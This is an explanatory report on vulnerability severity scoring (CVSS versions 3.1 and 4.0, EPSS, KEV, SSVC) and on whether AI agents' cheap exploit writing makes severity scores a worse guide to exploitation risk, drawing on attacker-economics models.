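# Vulnerability severity scores and the risk posed by automated attackers

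## Severity, likelihood and risk: the measures and the question

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone break its security, for instance by reading private files or running their own programs on somebody else's machine. When a vendor learns of one, it issues a patch, which everyone who runs the product then has to install. Patches need testing and often require taking a system out of service for a while, so large organisations never finish patching. Wixey, in *Prioritizing patching*, a guide from the security company Sophos, cites research in which the median organisation could fix 15% of its open vulnerabilities in a given month. Meanwhile, the public catalogue took in about 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026 up to mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026).

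Attackers use very few vulnerabilities. Wixey puts the share that anyone ever detects in attacks at between 2% and 5%, and Cornelißen reports a more recent figure of about 1.4% from the security firm VulnCheck. A defender who knew which ones attackers would use could ignore nearly all the rest. Nobody knows, so defenders rank vulnerabilities, many of them by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates how bad a vulnerability is from 0 to 10. Part of the score reflects how hard the vulnerability is to attack, and the people who designed that part had human attackers in mind. AI agents, meaning language models that plan and carry out many steps with software tools, can now write working attack code cheaply and run it against many targets. A ranking based on human effort may therefore no longer put the dangerous vulnerabilities near the top, if it ever did.

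### From discovery to attack

The guides from FIRST, the non-profit body that maintains CVSS, include an invented example of a vulnerability in which a web server replies to a simple request from a stranger on the network with the administrator's password.

Suppose a researcher finds this flaw and tells the vendor. The vendor obtains an identifier for it in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities that the MITRE Corporation, another US non-profit, has run with government money since 1999. Many large vendors can assign identifiers for their own products. An identifier such as CVE-2014-3566 lets the vendor, the makers of scanning tools and the server's owner be sure that they mean the same flaw. Some vulnerabilities never get one, because nobody reports them or because they are in software that a company wrote only for its own use.

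An analyst, often the vendor's own, then scores the flaw by recording how an attacker would reach it and what the attacker would gain. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) for version 3.1 of the scale gives the password example 7.5, and its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) gives it 8.8. Both scores fall in the High band, from 7.0 to 8.9. In both guides, FIRST tells the analyst to count only the loss of the password. An attacker might well log in with it and take over the server, but the score leaves out that damage because the analyst does not know whether there is anywhere to log in.

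Until spring 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, routinely added a second score through its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds details to CVE entries. Harold Booth of NIST told a conference in April that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST (2026) has since stopped routinely scoring vulnerabilities that already have a score when they arrive.

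The vendor then publishes the entry and the patch, ideally together. From that moment attackers can study both, and they can learn a good deal about where the flaw was by comparing the old code with the new. They want an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability to attack a system. A vulnerability that attackers exploit before a fix exists is a zero-day. One that they exploit after the vendor has disclosed and patched it is an n-day, and the victims are people who have not yet installed the patch.

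Those people may have little time. An adviser at the security firm Recorded Future put the average time to exploitation at 72 hours in 2025 and 24 hours in 2026 (Carrier Management, 2026), though any such average depends on when the count starts. Google's threat analysts think attackers may now be using language models to compare product versions and patches because that is easier than finding new zero-days (Greig, 2026, in *Google*).

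### Three different quantities

The severity of the password flaw stayed the same throughout that story. Severity is how bad a vulnerability is in itself, and it is conditional. Wixey points out that a CVSS score describes what follows if an attacker has already found the vulnerability, somebody develops an exploit, the exploit works, and the reasonable worst case then happens.

Likelihood is the chance that somebody will exploit the vulnerability, and it changes over time. It is close to zero while only the researcher knows about the flaw. It rises when the patch comes out, and again if someone publishes an exploit that others can copy.

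Risk is the expected harm in a given place, which is the chance that someone exploits the vulnerability there multiplied by the damage. A hospital that runs the server on the open internet and a laboratory that runs it on a closed network face the same severity and the same worldwide likelihood, but their risks are very different. Ranking vulnerabilities by risk can also give a different order from ranking them by severity. Suppose one vulnerability would cost a firm $1 million and has a 0.1% chance of exploitation there this year, while another would cost $50,000 and has a 10% chance. The expected losses are $1,000 and $5,000, so the firm should fix the second vulnerability before the first, even though the first is more severe.

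NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk", and both of FIRST's guides warn against using the score alone to assess risk. The CVSS specification was once less clear about this. Wixey found that version 2, from 2007, used "risk" 21 times and "severity" three times, while version 4 uses "risk" three times and "severity" 41 times. Version 2 also presented the scale as a way for managers to find the vulnerabilities that "pose the greatest risk".

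Most practice still follows the older idea. Since 2007 the card-payment industry has required merchants who process credit cards to show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scored 4.0 or higher. So it is fair to ask how well severity measures risk, even though FIRST says it is not meant to. It can measure risk poorly, because the score does not account for how many systems a vulnerability exposes. POODLE, the weakness behind CVE-2014-3566, affected almost a million websites when it became public, but its version 3 score is 3.4, which is Low.

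### Four measures in use

CVSS is meant to measure severity. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* version 4.0 specification describes its output as severity relative to other vulnerabilities. Databases publish the Base score, the part meant to hold everywhere and at all times. FIRST thinks that adjusting this score for current threats and for a user's own systems brings it much closer to risk, but NIST publishes only the Base score and leaves the adjustments to users. When a vendor discloses no details, NIST assumes the worst and enters 10.0, so the vulnerabilities with the highest score include some about which the public knows almost nothing.

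The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also maintained by FIRST, is a statistical model of likelihood. Every day, it estimates the probability that exploitation activity will occur somewhere in the next 30 days for each CVE. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells users to rely on other methods for the rest of a risk analysis.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation. A vulnerability is either listed or not. The catalog bears on likelihood only by recording past exploitation, since a vulnerability is added after someone has already been attacked through it.

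Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) comes closest to assessing the risk to a particular organisation. It is a decision tree devised by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and CISA has its own version. Risk Based Prioritization's *EPSS User Guide* (2024) describes it as customised to the impact that exploitation would have on the organisation. The user answers a few questions, such as whether attacks have begun and whether attackers could automate them, and receives an instruction (act now, or wait for the next routine update) instead of a number.

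### What it would mean to track risk

"CVSS doesn't track risk" can mean several things, and people who argue about it are often not arguing about the same one.

The least demanding test is whether more dangerous vulnerabilities rank above less dangerous ones. A team that works down a list from the top needs nothing more.

Most institutions, though, use a threshold, such as "fix everything above 7.0 this month", so it matters where the threshold is set. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, the company that builds the EPSS model, reports that more than half of all published vulnerabilities score 7.0 or higher. Nobody set that threshold by measuring danger. For CVSS version 4.0, FIRST asked its working group of more than 30 people to mark the boundaries between the bands on a list in order of severity, and averaged the five replies it received. The aim was to stay compatible with the bands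 of version 3.

The strictest test is whether predicted probabilities match how often exploitation occurs. About one in ten of the vulnerabilities that EPSS scores at 10% should be exploited within the 30-day window. This test does not apply to CVSS, because its scores are not probabilities.

A scale can do well on one test and badly on another. If 1.4% of vulnerabilities are exploited, a forecaster who gave every vulnerability a 1.4% chance would be perfectly calibrated but would not rank them at all. Halving every probability in a perfect ranking would keep the order but make the forecasts wrong. The effect of a threshold can also change even when the ranking improves. Empirical Security's *EPSS* describes how the same threshold began to produce a different amount of work when version 4 of EPSS was introduced, so an organisation that kept its old threshold had in effect changed its policy.

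For rules that draw a line, the field uses a pair of measures that Roytman and Jacobs (2019), in *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System*, the talk that introduced EPSS, took over from information retrieval. Coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that a rule selects. Efficiency is the share of selected vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. Imagine 100,000 vulnerabilities, of which attackers exploit 2,000, and two rules for choosing what to fix:

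| | Selected | Exploited ones among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 50,000 | 1,600 | 80% | 3.2% |
| Rule B | 5,000 | 1,200 | 60% | 24% |

Rule A misses 400 exploited vulnerabilities and Rule B misses 800. However, 50,000 vulnerabilities chosen at random would include about 1,000 exploited ones, so Rule A is only 1.6 times as good as chance, while Rule B is 12 times as good. Workload also matters, and Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* lists it as a third measure, effort. If the organisation can fix 15,000 vulnerabilities, it can fix everything Rule B selects and have two-thirds of its capacity left. It can fix only 30% of what Rule A selects, and if it takes them in no particular order, it catches about 480 exploited vulnerabilities, an actual coverage of 24%.

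Roytman and Jacobs estimate that a rule of "CVSS 7.0 or higher" has roughly 45–65% coverage and 5–7% efficiency. Both measures count a vulnerability that attackers used once the same as one they used against a million machines, and neither includes exploitation that nobody detects.

### Two claims, and what could settle them

The claim that CVSS was always a weak guide to exploitation is independent of the claim that AI agents have made it weaker, since scores could have been a poor guide for twenty years and be no worse today. People often confuse the two, usually by citing evidence for the first in support of the second.

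The second claim is also hard to pin down, because more exploitation does not by itself make the score a worse guide. Suppose automated attackers double the number of exploited vulnerabilities in the example, from 2,000 to 4,000. If the additional 2,000 resemble the original ones, Rule A catches 3,200 of the 4,000, so its coverage stays at 80% and its efficiency doubles to 6.4%. If the attackers instead choose the additional 2,000 without regard to the score, half of them fall in Rule A's half of the catalogue, and the rule catches 2,600. Coverage drops to 65%, but efficiency still rises to 5.2%. A change in which vulnerabilities attackers pick would make the score a worse guide, but anyone who watched only efficiency would think that things had improved.

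Comparing 2026 with earlier years is also difficult because the catalogue changed along with the attackers. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the 2026 surge in entries to people searching code with AI, according to Cornelißen. More organisations can now issue CVE identifiers, which adds entries for reasons unrelated to danger, so Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of exploitation, does not divide exploited vulnerabilities by published ones. Since April 2026, fewer of the scores have come from NIST. If CVSS did worse in 2026, any of these changes could be part of the cause.

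The scoring formula limits how much a collapse in attackers' effort could distort the ranking, because it fixes how many points depend on that effort. Economic reasoning about attackers can predict the direction of the effect but not its size. Records of exploitation from before capable agents existed are the natural test of the first claim, but they serve only as a baseline for the second. Forecasting models offer an indirect check, because a model that learned attackers' old habits should become less accurate if those habits change.

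The most direct evidence on the second claim comes from controlled tests, in which researchers give agents vulnerabilities that already have scores and see whether the agents can exploit the ones rated hard. These tests measure what agents can do, which may differ from what criminals choose to do with them. Attacks observed in 2025 and 2026 show what attackers actually chose, but a victim can seldom tell whether a person or an agent wrote the exploit. New rules at public agencies are weaker evidence than either, because an agency may drop a score for unrelated reasons. NIST, for example, cited workload when it cut back its scoring.

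## How CVSS turns attacker effort into a number

To score a vulnerability, an analyst picks a value from a short list for each of several properties, which CVSS calls metrics, and a formula calculates the score from those values. FIRST released version 4.0 of CVSS in November 2023 and the NVD supports it, but many vendors and vulnerability registries still publish version 3.1 scores, according to Kaspersky's *All about CVSS*. Version 3.1 is also easier to check, since its formula needs only a pocket calculator.

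### The version 3.1 formula

The version 3.1 Base score has eight metrics. Four measure exploitability, meaning how an attacker gets in. Three measure impact, meaning how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the victim loses. The eighth, Scope, records whether the damage spreads past the security boundary of the flawed component. In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, every value except those of Scope carries a numerical weight:

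| Metric | What it records | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity | Obstacles outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | The account the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction | Whether somebody else has to do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
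| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

When Scope is Unchanged, the calculation has four steps:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction
- Impact Sub-Score = 1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)
- Impact = 6.42 × Impact Sub-Score
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a ceiling of 10 (and 0 if there is no impact)

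Suppose anyone on the internet can exploit a vulnerability without an account or any action by a user, and doing so gives them full control of the machine. The Impact Sub-Score is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44, or 0.915, which is multiplied by 6.42 to give an Impact of 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8 and is rated Critical.

Changing only Attack Complexity from Low to High reduces Exploitability to 2.22, the sum to 8.09 and the score to 8.1, which is High. If AI agents removed that difficulty entirely, the published score of 8.1 would be 1.7 points and one severity band too low.

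On other vulnerabilities the same change is usually worth less, because the formula multiplies the exploitability weights together and any other obstacle shrinks the product:

| Vulnerability | Score if complexity is Low | Score if complexity is High | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, no account, no user action, total loss | 9.8 | 8.1 | 1.7 |
| The same, but a user has to act | 8.8 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
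| Local, ordinary account needed, total loss | 7.8 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| Network, no account, no user action, loss of confidentiality only | 7.5 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Of the four vulnerabilities, only the one in the last row, where the web server discloses its administrator's password, drops below 7.0. An organisation that fixes everything from 7.0 up would therefore fix the other three whichever value the analyst chose. When Scope is Changed, the formula uses a different impact equation and multiplies the total by 1.08. This raises the largest possible difference to 1.8 points, which is never enough to move a vulnerability by more than one band.

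The ceiling on the error is this low because exploitability contributes at most 3.9 points to the score when Scope is Unchanged, while impact can contribute 5.9. Sorting by Base score can therefore put a very hard attack above a very easy one. The easiest attack the metrics can describe scores 5.3 if it leaks only a little information. The hardest, which requires physical access, an administrator's account, a user's help and conditions outside the attacker's control, scores 6.0 if it causes a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

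These weights came from expert judgement, not from observing attackers. FIRST explains that its working group described real vulnerabilities with the metrics and assigned each to a severity band by judgement. The group and the consultancy Deloitte & Touche then adjusted the formula's parameters until the output matched those judgements, accepting a deviation of up to half a point. A combination that the group thought High can therefore score from 6.6 to 9.3. The gap between 0.77 and 0.44 reflects how much worse the experts thought an easy attack was than a hard one, not a measured difference in how long the attacks take.

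### What Attack Complexity counts

In CVSS version 3.1, Attack Complexity is High when the attacker has to "invest in some measurable amount of effort in preparation or execution" before expecting success. Despite that wording, according to a footnote in FIRST's specification, High means only that some effort is necessary, not how much. The value therefore doesn't measure how long a skilled person would need to build an exploit, and an obstacle that takes an afternoon to overcome gets the same value as one that takes a year.

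In both versions of the CVSS guidance, FIRST tells analysts to assume an attacker who already knows the target system well, including its usual configuration and default defences. If an attack succeeds every time, its complexity is Low "independent of the attacker's knowledge or capabilities". If an expert needs three months to write an exploit that then works at the first attempt on every machine, Attack Complexity is still Low, and the Base score doesn't reflect the three months of work.

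FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* explains that, unless a user supplies threat information, the formula also assumes that the attacker has a functional exploit, even though only 3% to 5% of CVEs have known ones. This matters for the claim that AI has made CVSS worse, because AI agents have reduced the effort of writing exploits, and the Base score mostly never took that effort into account. If anything, easier exploit writing makes the worst-case assumption true more often.

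The remaining obstacles hinder even an attacker with the right code, and CVSS versions 3.1 and 4.0 classify them differently. Version 3.1 put them all under Attack Complexity. FIRST split that metric in version 4.0 because it gave the same penalty to very unequal obstacles. For example, defeating address space randomisation, which shuffles where a program keeps its data in memory, takes far more engineering than winning a race condition by repeating an attack until two operations happen to overlap at the right moment.

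FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) limits Attack Complexity to security measures that the attacker has to evade and target-specific secrets that reconnaissance can't reveal. It excludes the time or number of attempts an attack takes. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that hinder the attacker but aren't security measures. Its values are None and Present.

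| Obstacle | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 | Could an AI agent make it cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out how the target is configured | Complexity High | Does not count if reconnaissance is enough | Yes |
| Winning a race condition | Complexity High | Requirements Present | Slightly, since simple scripts already retry |
| Getting past memory protections | Complexity High | Complexity High | Yes |
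| Obtaining a secret unique to each target | Complexity High | Complexity High | Seldom, since the attacker has to break something else first |
| Sitting on the network path between victim and server | Complexity High | Requirements Present | No |

The last column is a judgement about the kind of work involved, and tests of agents could show parts of it to be wrong. Still, it suggests that AI does not entirely erase Attack Complexity in either version. In version 3.1, the metric mixes obstacles that patient engineering can overcome with obstacles that depend on where the attacker is. Version 4.0 separates the two somewhat better, but its Attack Complexity still covers both memory protections, which an agent may learn to defeat, and cryptographic keys, which it probably cannot guess.

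### The other exploitability metrics

Attack Vector should be the metric least affected by automated attackers. A vulnerability that requires someone to plug a device into a laptop still requires that when the attacker has a language model. FIRST gives network vulnerabilities the largest weight because more people can reach them, and AI agents do not change who can reach a vulnerability. They may increase the number of people who could exploit it once they reach it, but that applies to every value of the metric.

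Automated attackers would have little effect on the Privileges Required value, which depends on whether exploiting the vulnerability requires an account. An attacker could use an agent to steal a password first, or to find another vulnerability that supplies the access, but FIRST excludes the method of obtaining credentials from the metric. The value would therefore stay the same even if the obstacle became smaller in practice.

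User Interaction is less clear. Models can write convincing messages in any language and tailor them to each recipient, so an attack that needs somebody to open a file may succeed more often than before. The person still has to open the file, so "Required" remains the correct value. But the score reduction for that value, a full point in the example above (9.8 without user action, 8.8 with it), may now be too large.

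The same distinction applies to Attack Complexity. People who say that AI has made a score wrong could mean that the analyst should now choose a different value, or that the value is correct but the formula deducts too much for it. Under FIRST's definitions, the second is nearly always the problem. A vulnerability that depends on a race condition still gets the same value, so rescoring old vulnerabilities by the existing rules would change very little.

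If agents completely removed attack complexity and user interaction as obstacles, a vulnerability that lets an attacker read and alter everything and shut the system down would deserve a score of 9.8 instead of 7.5, an error of 2.3 points. For a vulnerability that lets an attacker read and alter everything but not shut the system down, the score would rise from 6.8 to 9.1, which is two bands, from Medium to Critical. These errors are upper bounds. Nobody has shown that either obstacle has gone away entirely, so the real error should be smaller.

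### How version 4.0 gets its scores

Version 4.0 has no short formula to which an analyst could add a weight. Its metrics can be combined in about 15 million ways, but there are only 101 possible scores, from 0.0 to 10.0. FIRST wanted expert judgement on the whole range, but its volunteers could not compare 15 million combinations, so the working group sorted them into groups.

CVSS version 4.0 reduces each set of related metrics to a few levels. Attack Vector, Privileges Required and User Interaction together have three levels. Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements together have two. Damage to the vulnerable system, combined with how much its owner depends on it, has five. Damage to other systems has three levels, and so does the state of known exploits. This gives 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 combinations, which FIRST calls MacroVectors.

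Experts then compared pairs of MacroVectors and judged which was more severe. The working group ranked the MacroVectors from these judgments using the Elo method, which chess federations use to rate players. Each comparison counts as a match, and a larger gap in points means a higher chance that an expert would call the higher-rated MacroVector more severe. After the working group set the boundaries between Low, Medium, High and Critical, a clustering algorithm assigned scores within each band so that MacroVectors with nearly equal points shared a score. A final step subtracts a small amount for combinations that are milder than the worst in their MacroVector.

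Like version 3.1, version 4.0 is based on expert judgments of severity. Its method is more transparent, and FIRST reports that the ranking stayed stable when it varied the settings. But the experts made their comparisons before the version's release in 2023, when AI agents could not yet write working exploits in any quantity. If those experts thought a hard attack was less severe because few people could carry it out, the scores still reflect that opinion.

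The effect on the score can be small, however. The network vulnerability that causes total loss of the machine and requires no account or user action scores 9.3 in FIRST's consumer guide. A vulnerability in OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely, differs only in that the attacker must also win a race condition (CVE-2024-6387). *CVSS v4.0*, from Checkmarx, a company that sells software security tools, scores it 9.2. Replacing the race with High Attack Complexity would also give 9.2, because both values fall in the same level. If an AI agent removed the obstacle, the score would be too low by 0.1 points, compared with 1.7 in version 3.1.

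That does not hold everywhere on the scale. In FIRST's consumer guide, the 9.3 vulnerability falls to 8.7 if a firewall limits it to the local network. It falls another full point, to 7.7, if the system also has intrusion prevention that raises Attack Complexity to High. Adding an Attack Requirement on top leaves the score at 7.7, because a single level covers both metrics and High Attack Complexity has already moved it to its lower value.

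The OpenSSH vulnerability also shows how much a score depends on the CVSS version. Checkmarx lists its version 3.1 score as 8.1, so version 4.0 raises it by 1.1 points, from High to Critical, with no change in the attackers or the software. Anyone who compares average scores from 2022 and 2026 will see differences of this kind and could easily mistake them for an effect of AI.

### Exploit Maturity and Automatable

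Two fields in version 4.0 relate more directly to automated attackers. Neither is part of the published Base score.

Exploit Maturity records whether attackers are known to have a way to exploit a vulnerability. Its values are Attacked, Proof-of-Concept and Unreported. FIRST allows "Unreported" only when the user knows of no public exploit code, no attempted attacks and no tools that simplify exploitation. The calculation assumes Attacked if the user enters nothing, and each milder value lowers the score, so the metric can never raise a Base score. FIRST offers it to people who complain that Base scores are too high. It has more influence in version 4.0 than its predecessor had in version 3.1, where an unproven exploit only multiplied the Base score by 0.91, reducing 9.8 to 9.0.

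Low-effort exploitation could do more harm to this adjustment than to Attack Complexity. A user who sees no public exploit lowers the score because an attacker would have to write one. That reasoning was sound when writing an exploit took a specialist weeks. If an agent can do it privately soon after the patch appears, a defender can infer much less from the lack of public code. A vulnerability also counts as Attacked if tools that simplify its exploitation, such as exploit toolkits, are "publicly or privately available", and FIRST does not settle whether a general-purpose AI agent that can exploit it is such a tool. If it is, much of the catalogue might belong in the top category, and the metric would do little to distinguish vulnerabilities.

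Version 3.1 had another such discount. Its Remediation Level metric multiplied the score by 0.95 once the vendor had issued an official fix, even though a fix doesn't protect systems that haven't installed it. FIRST retired the metric in version 4.0.

The Automatable metric records whether an attacker can reliably automate an attack across many targets, from finding them through preparing and delivering the exploit to running it. This is close to what a defender would want to know about AI agents. But it is one of the Supplemental metrics, which FIRST designed to have no effect on the score, so two vulnerabilities that differ only in whether attacks on them can be automated get the same score. Vendors can also leave the metric blank. Some organisations use it as a separate decision rule.

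### Objections to the instrument

Critics found fault with the formula well before AI agents became a concern. Jonathan Spring and colleagues at the CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, argued in 2018 that FIRST had not justified it, either formally or with data. One of their objections was that Low and High attack complexity are only ranks. Knowing that Low is worse than High doesn't justify scoring them 0.77 and 0.44, or multiplying those scores. The equation for Changed Scope, which raises a term to the fifteenth power, is hard to justify intuitively.

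NIST (2022) tested whether the version 3 equation reproduces the opinions of the people who maintain it, which is a modest standard. The researchers recorded the maintainers' judgements about which combinations are worse, found the scoring systems that agree completely with those judgements, and measured how far the official scores lie from those of the nearest such system. The average distance was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40, within the half-point tolerance that FIRST had allowed itself. NIST concluded that the equation represents expert opinion "closely though not perfectly", so users can rely on it to do what its makers intended without examining how it works.

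That answers part of Spring's objection. The odd arithmetic does little damage, because the scores it produces are close to those the experts would have given anyway. But this doesn't show whether the experts were right about what attackers can do, which matters more here. An equation that accurately reproduces their judgements about human attackers would keep doing so after those judgements had gone out of date.

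Analysts also disagree about which values to enter. Researchers who surveyed CVSS users found that they rated some metrics inconsistently, even for common types of vulnerability. When 59 of those users scored the same vulnerabilities again later, 68% gave severity ratings that differed from their own earlier ones. For the worst network vulnerabilities, entering Low instead of High for Attack Complexity raises the score by 1.7 points. The formula could be off by that much if AI had removed the difficulty entirely, so any effect of AI on this metric would be hard to distinguish from disagreement among analysts.

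FIRST usually responds to complaints about CVSS by distinguishing severity from risk, and version 4.0 reinforces the distinction with labels. FIRST wants scores that use only Base metrics labeled CVSS-B, and scores that also account for threats and the user's environment labeled CVSS-BTE. The response is partly fair, since anyone who patches by Base score alone is ignoring FIRST's instructions.

It does not quite solve the problem, because the Base score partly reflects likelihood. FIRST says it weights network vulnerabilities more heavily because they have more potential attackers, which affects how probable an attack is but has little to do with how bad one would be. The exploitability metrics make most sense as rough stand-ins for likelihood, so an out-of-date view of attackers can make a severity score misleading too. Spring's objection also still applies, since a severity formula needs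 justifying as much as a risk formula does.

### Who assigns the scores

The vendor usually assigns a vulnerability's CVSS score. FIRST expects vendors to know the most about their own products, but a vendor may also prefer a low score. The second score that NIST used to add routinely gave users some protection against this.

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to add details to every entry in the vulnerability catalogue. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Staff added details to almost 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind. The backlog had been growing since early 2024 (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*, 2026).

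Besides ending the duplicate scores, the new policy has NIST promptly add details only to entries with the greatest potential for widespread impact. The rest go into the catalogue marked "Lowest Priority", and NIST moved backlogged entries published before March 2026 into a category with no scheduled date. Vulnerabilities in CISA's KEV catalog were never in the backlog because NIST has always handled them first. For the others, users can request a score by email. NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some high-impact vulnerabilities.

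As a result, many vulnerabilities now have only the vendor's score, and those published without a score may not get one for some time. A defender whose rule is "fix everything above 7.0" has to decide how to handle unscored vulnerabilities. Under the old arrangement, two analysts could both be wrong, but users could at least see from a gap between their scores that the judgement was uncertain.

NIST is developing automated systems to cope with the volume, and language models are an obvious candidate. Researchers who gave more than 31,000 CVE entries to general-purpose models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, found that the models beat a simple baseline by a wide margin on some metrics, such as the effect on availability, but only modestly on Attack Complexity. Descriptions often left out details needed for scoring, and the models tended to misjudge the same entries, so combining their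 answers improved the results only slightly.

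## What cheap exploitation does to an attacker's choices

A criminal choosing what to attack considers how many machines a vulnerability gives access to and how much money each would bring in, and the Base score measures neither. Most vulnerabilities give access to too few machines or bring in too little money from each. Long before AI agents could write exploits, researchers used these two factors to explain why attackers ignore most vulnerabilities, and their explanations depend on attacks being expensive.

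### Why most users escape

Close to two billion people used the internet in 2010. Many neglected basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm each year. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) attributes this to the effort needed to reach each victim. Some attacks scale, so that sending a scam email to a million people takes hardly more effort than sending it to a thousand. Others take work for every victim, such as studying a company before writing to its accountant in the director's name. An attacker who has to do this work needs victims worth far more than average, and there are few of those, so most people never experience most kinds of attack.

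Herley, who worked at Microsoft Research, set out the condition for a profitable attack in a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. The average gain across failed and successful attempts has to exceed the total cost, which includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money.

Profitable victims are hard to identify. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and that the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable people as among everyone else. Herley points out that a mammogram, after decades of refinement, is positive only about 14.5 times as often in women with cancer as in women without it. Attackers with a poor test either waste money on the wrong people or leave most of the right ones alone. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley,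 2012) had already analysed this problem for email fraud.

This protection depends heavily on the cost of an attempt. If an attempt became 50 times cheaper and the gain stayed the same, the attacker could accept one success in 1,000. The sign would then need to be only 10 times as common among profitable victims as among unprofitable ones, a ratio the mammogram already exceeds.

Herley also points out that address space randomisation, one of the memory protections that CVSS counts under Attack Complexity, turns a scalable attack into one that doesn't scale. A High value for that metric could therefore once help identify vulnerabilities that were poorly suited to mass attacks, even though FIRST never defined it in economic terms.

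### The work-averse attacker

Herley's argument is mainly about which people attackers choose. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, apply similar reasoning to which vulnerabilities attackers choose. Their attacker pays a large sum up front to build an exploit and then almost nothing to keep using it. The exploit's returns shrink as owners patch their machines, and the attacker keeps using it until they are low enough to justify paying for another.

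In the model, attackers put off building a new exploit as long as

C / (r × N) > δ / (λ + δ) × Δθ

Here C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue per machine, N is the number of machines in the population, λ is the patching rate, δ measures how much the attacker prefers money now to money later, and Δθ is the extra share of machines that the new exploit would open. Suppose that λ and δ are equal, so the fraction on the right is one half, and that the new exploit would open another 10% of machines. The attacker then waits if the exploit costs more than 5% of what the whole population would bring in. If the new vulnerability is in the same version of the same program as the old one, Δθ is zero, and the attacker waits if the new exploit costs anything at all.

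To test this, Allodi and colleagues used data that the security company Symantec collected in 2013, covering more than a million machines for up to three years. From these data they compiled 2.3 million records of successive attacks on similar machines. In every type of software, the most common pattern was a repeat attack on the same vulnerability. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the study, estimated an exploit's working life at two years.

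In one exception to the model, attackers used two different vulnerabilities in version 7 of Internet Explorer, which the model rules out when exploits take a lot of work to develop. The public exploit code for one was a rearranged copy of the code for the other, so the second exploit took almost no extra work. One pair is weak evidence, but it fits the model's prediction for exploits that take little work, and AI agents could make additional exploits this easy to develop for many more vulnerabilities. If exploits took no work at all, the model's attacker would be the one most security standards assume, who may use any vulnerability at any time.

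The evidence that attackers prefer easy vulnerabilities is weaker. Allodi and colleagues found that attacks on vulnerabilities with low complexity (as defined in version 2 of CVSS) reached roughly 20% to 37% fewer machines, depending on the statistical method. They took this as a sign that a cheap exploit can be profitable with fewer targets. Without assuming their model, the same result could mean that attackers make less use of easy vulnerabilities. The regression explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines attackers hit.

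They admit that other causes could produce the same slow turnover. Perhaps the few people who could write reliable exploits had no time to write more. That possibility matters more for understanding attackers in 2013 than for predicting the effect of AI agents, because an agent that writes exploits eases shortages of both skill and money.

### When an attack pays

A simpler model shows how cheap exploitation changes the order in which attackers prefer vulnerabilities. An attack pays when

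N × p × v > F + N × c

where N is the number of targets the attacker can reach, p the share of attempts that succeed, v the gain per victim, F the cost of building the exploit and c the cost of handling each target. The three vulnerabilities below are invented for illustration. In each, half of the attempts succeed, and each target costs $5 to handle.

| | Targets | Gain per victim | Exploit cost | Profit | Profit if exploits cost 1/50 | Profit if handling costs 1/50 | Profit if both do |
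|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: easy, valuable targets | 2,000 | $100 | $5,000 | $85,000 | $89,900 | $94,800 | $99,700 |
| B: difficult, valuable targets | 2,000 | $100 | $150,000 | −$60,000 | $87,000 | −$50,200 | $96,800 |
| C: easy, low-value targets | 60,000 | $5 | $5,000 | −$155,000 | −$150,100 | $139,000 | $143,900 |

At the original costs, a sensible attacker uses only A. If only exploit writing gets cheaper, the difficult vulnerability, B, becomes worthwhile, but C barely improves. If only the cost of handling each target falls, C becomes worthwhile and B still loses money. When both costs fall by the same factor, C goes from the worst choice to the best. Once costs are small, profit is close to N × p × v, so the ranking depends on reach and value. The gap between A and B shrinks from $145,000 to $2,900.

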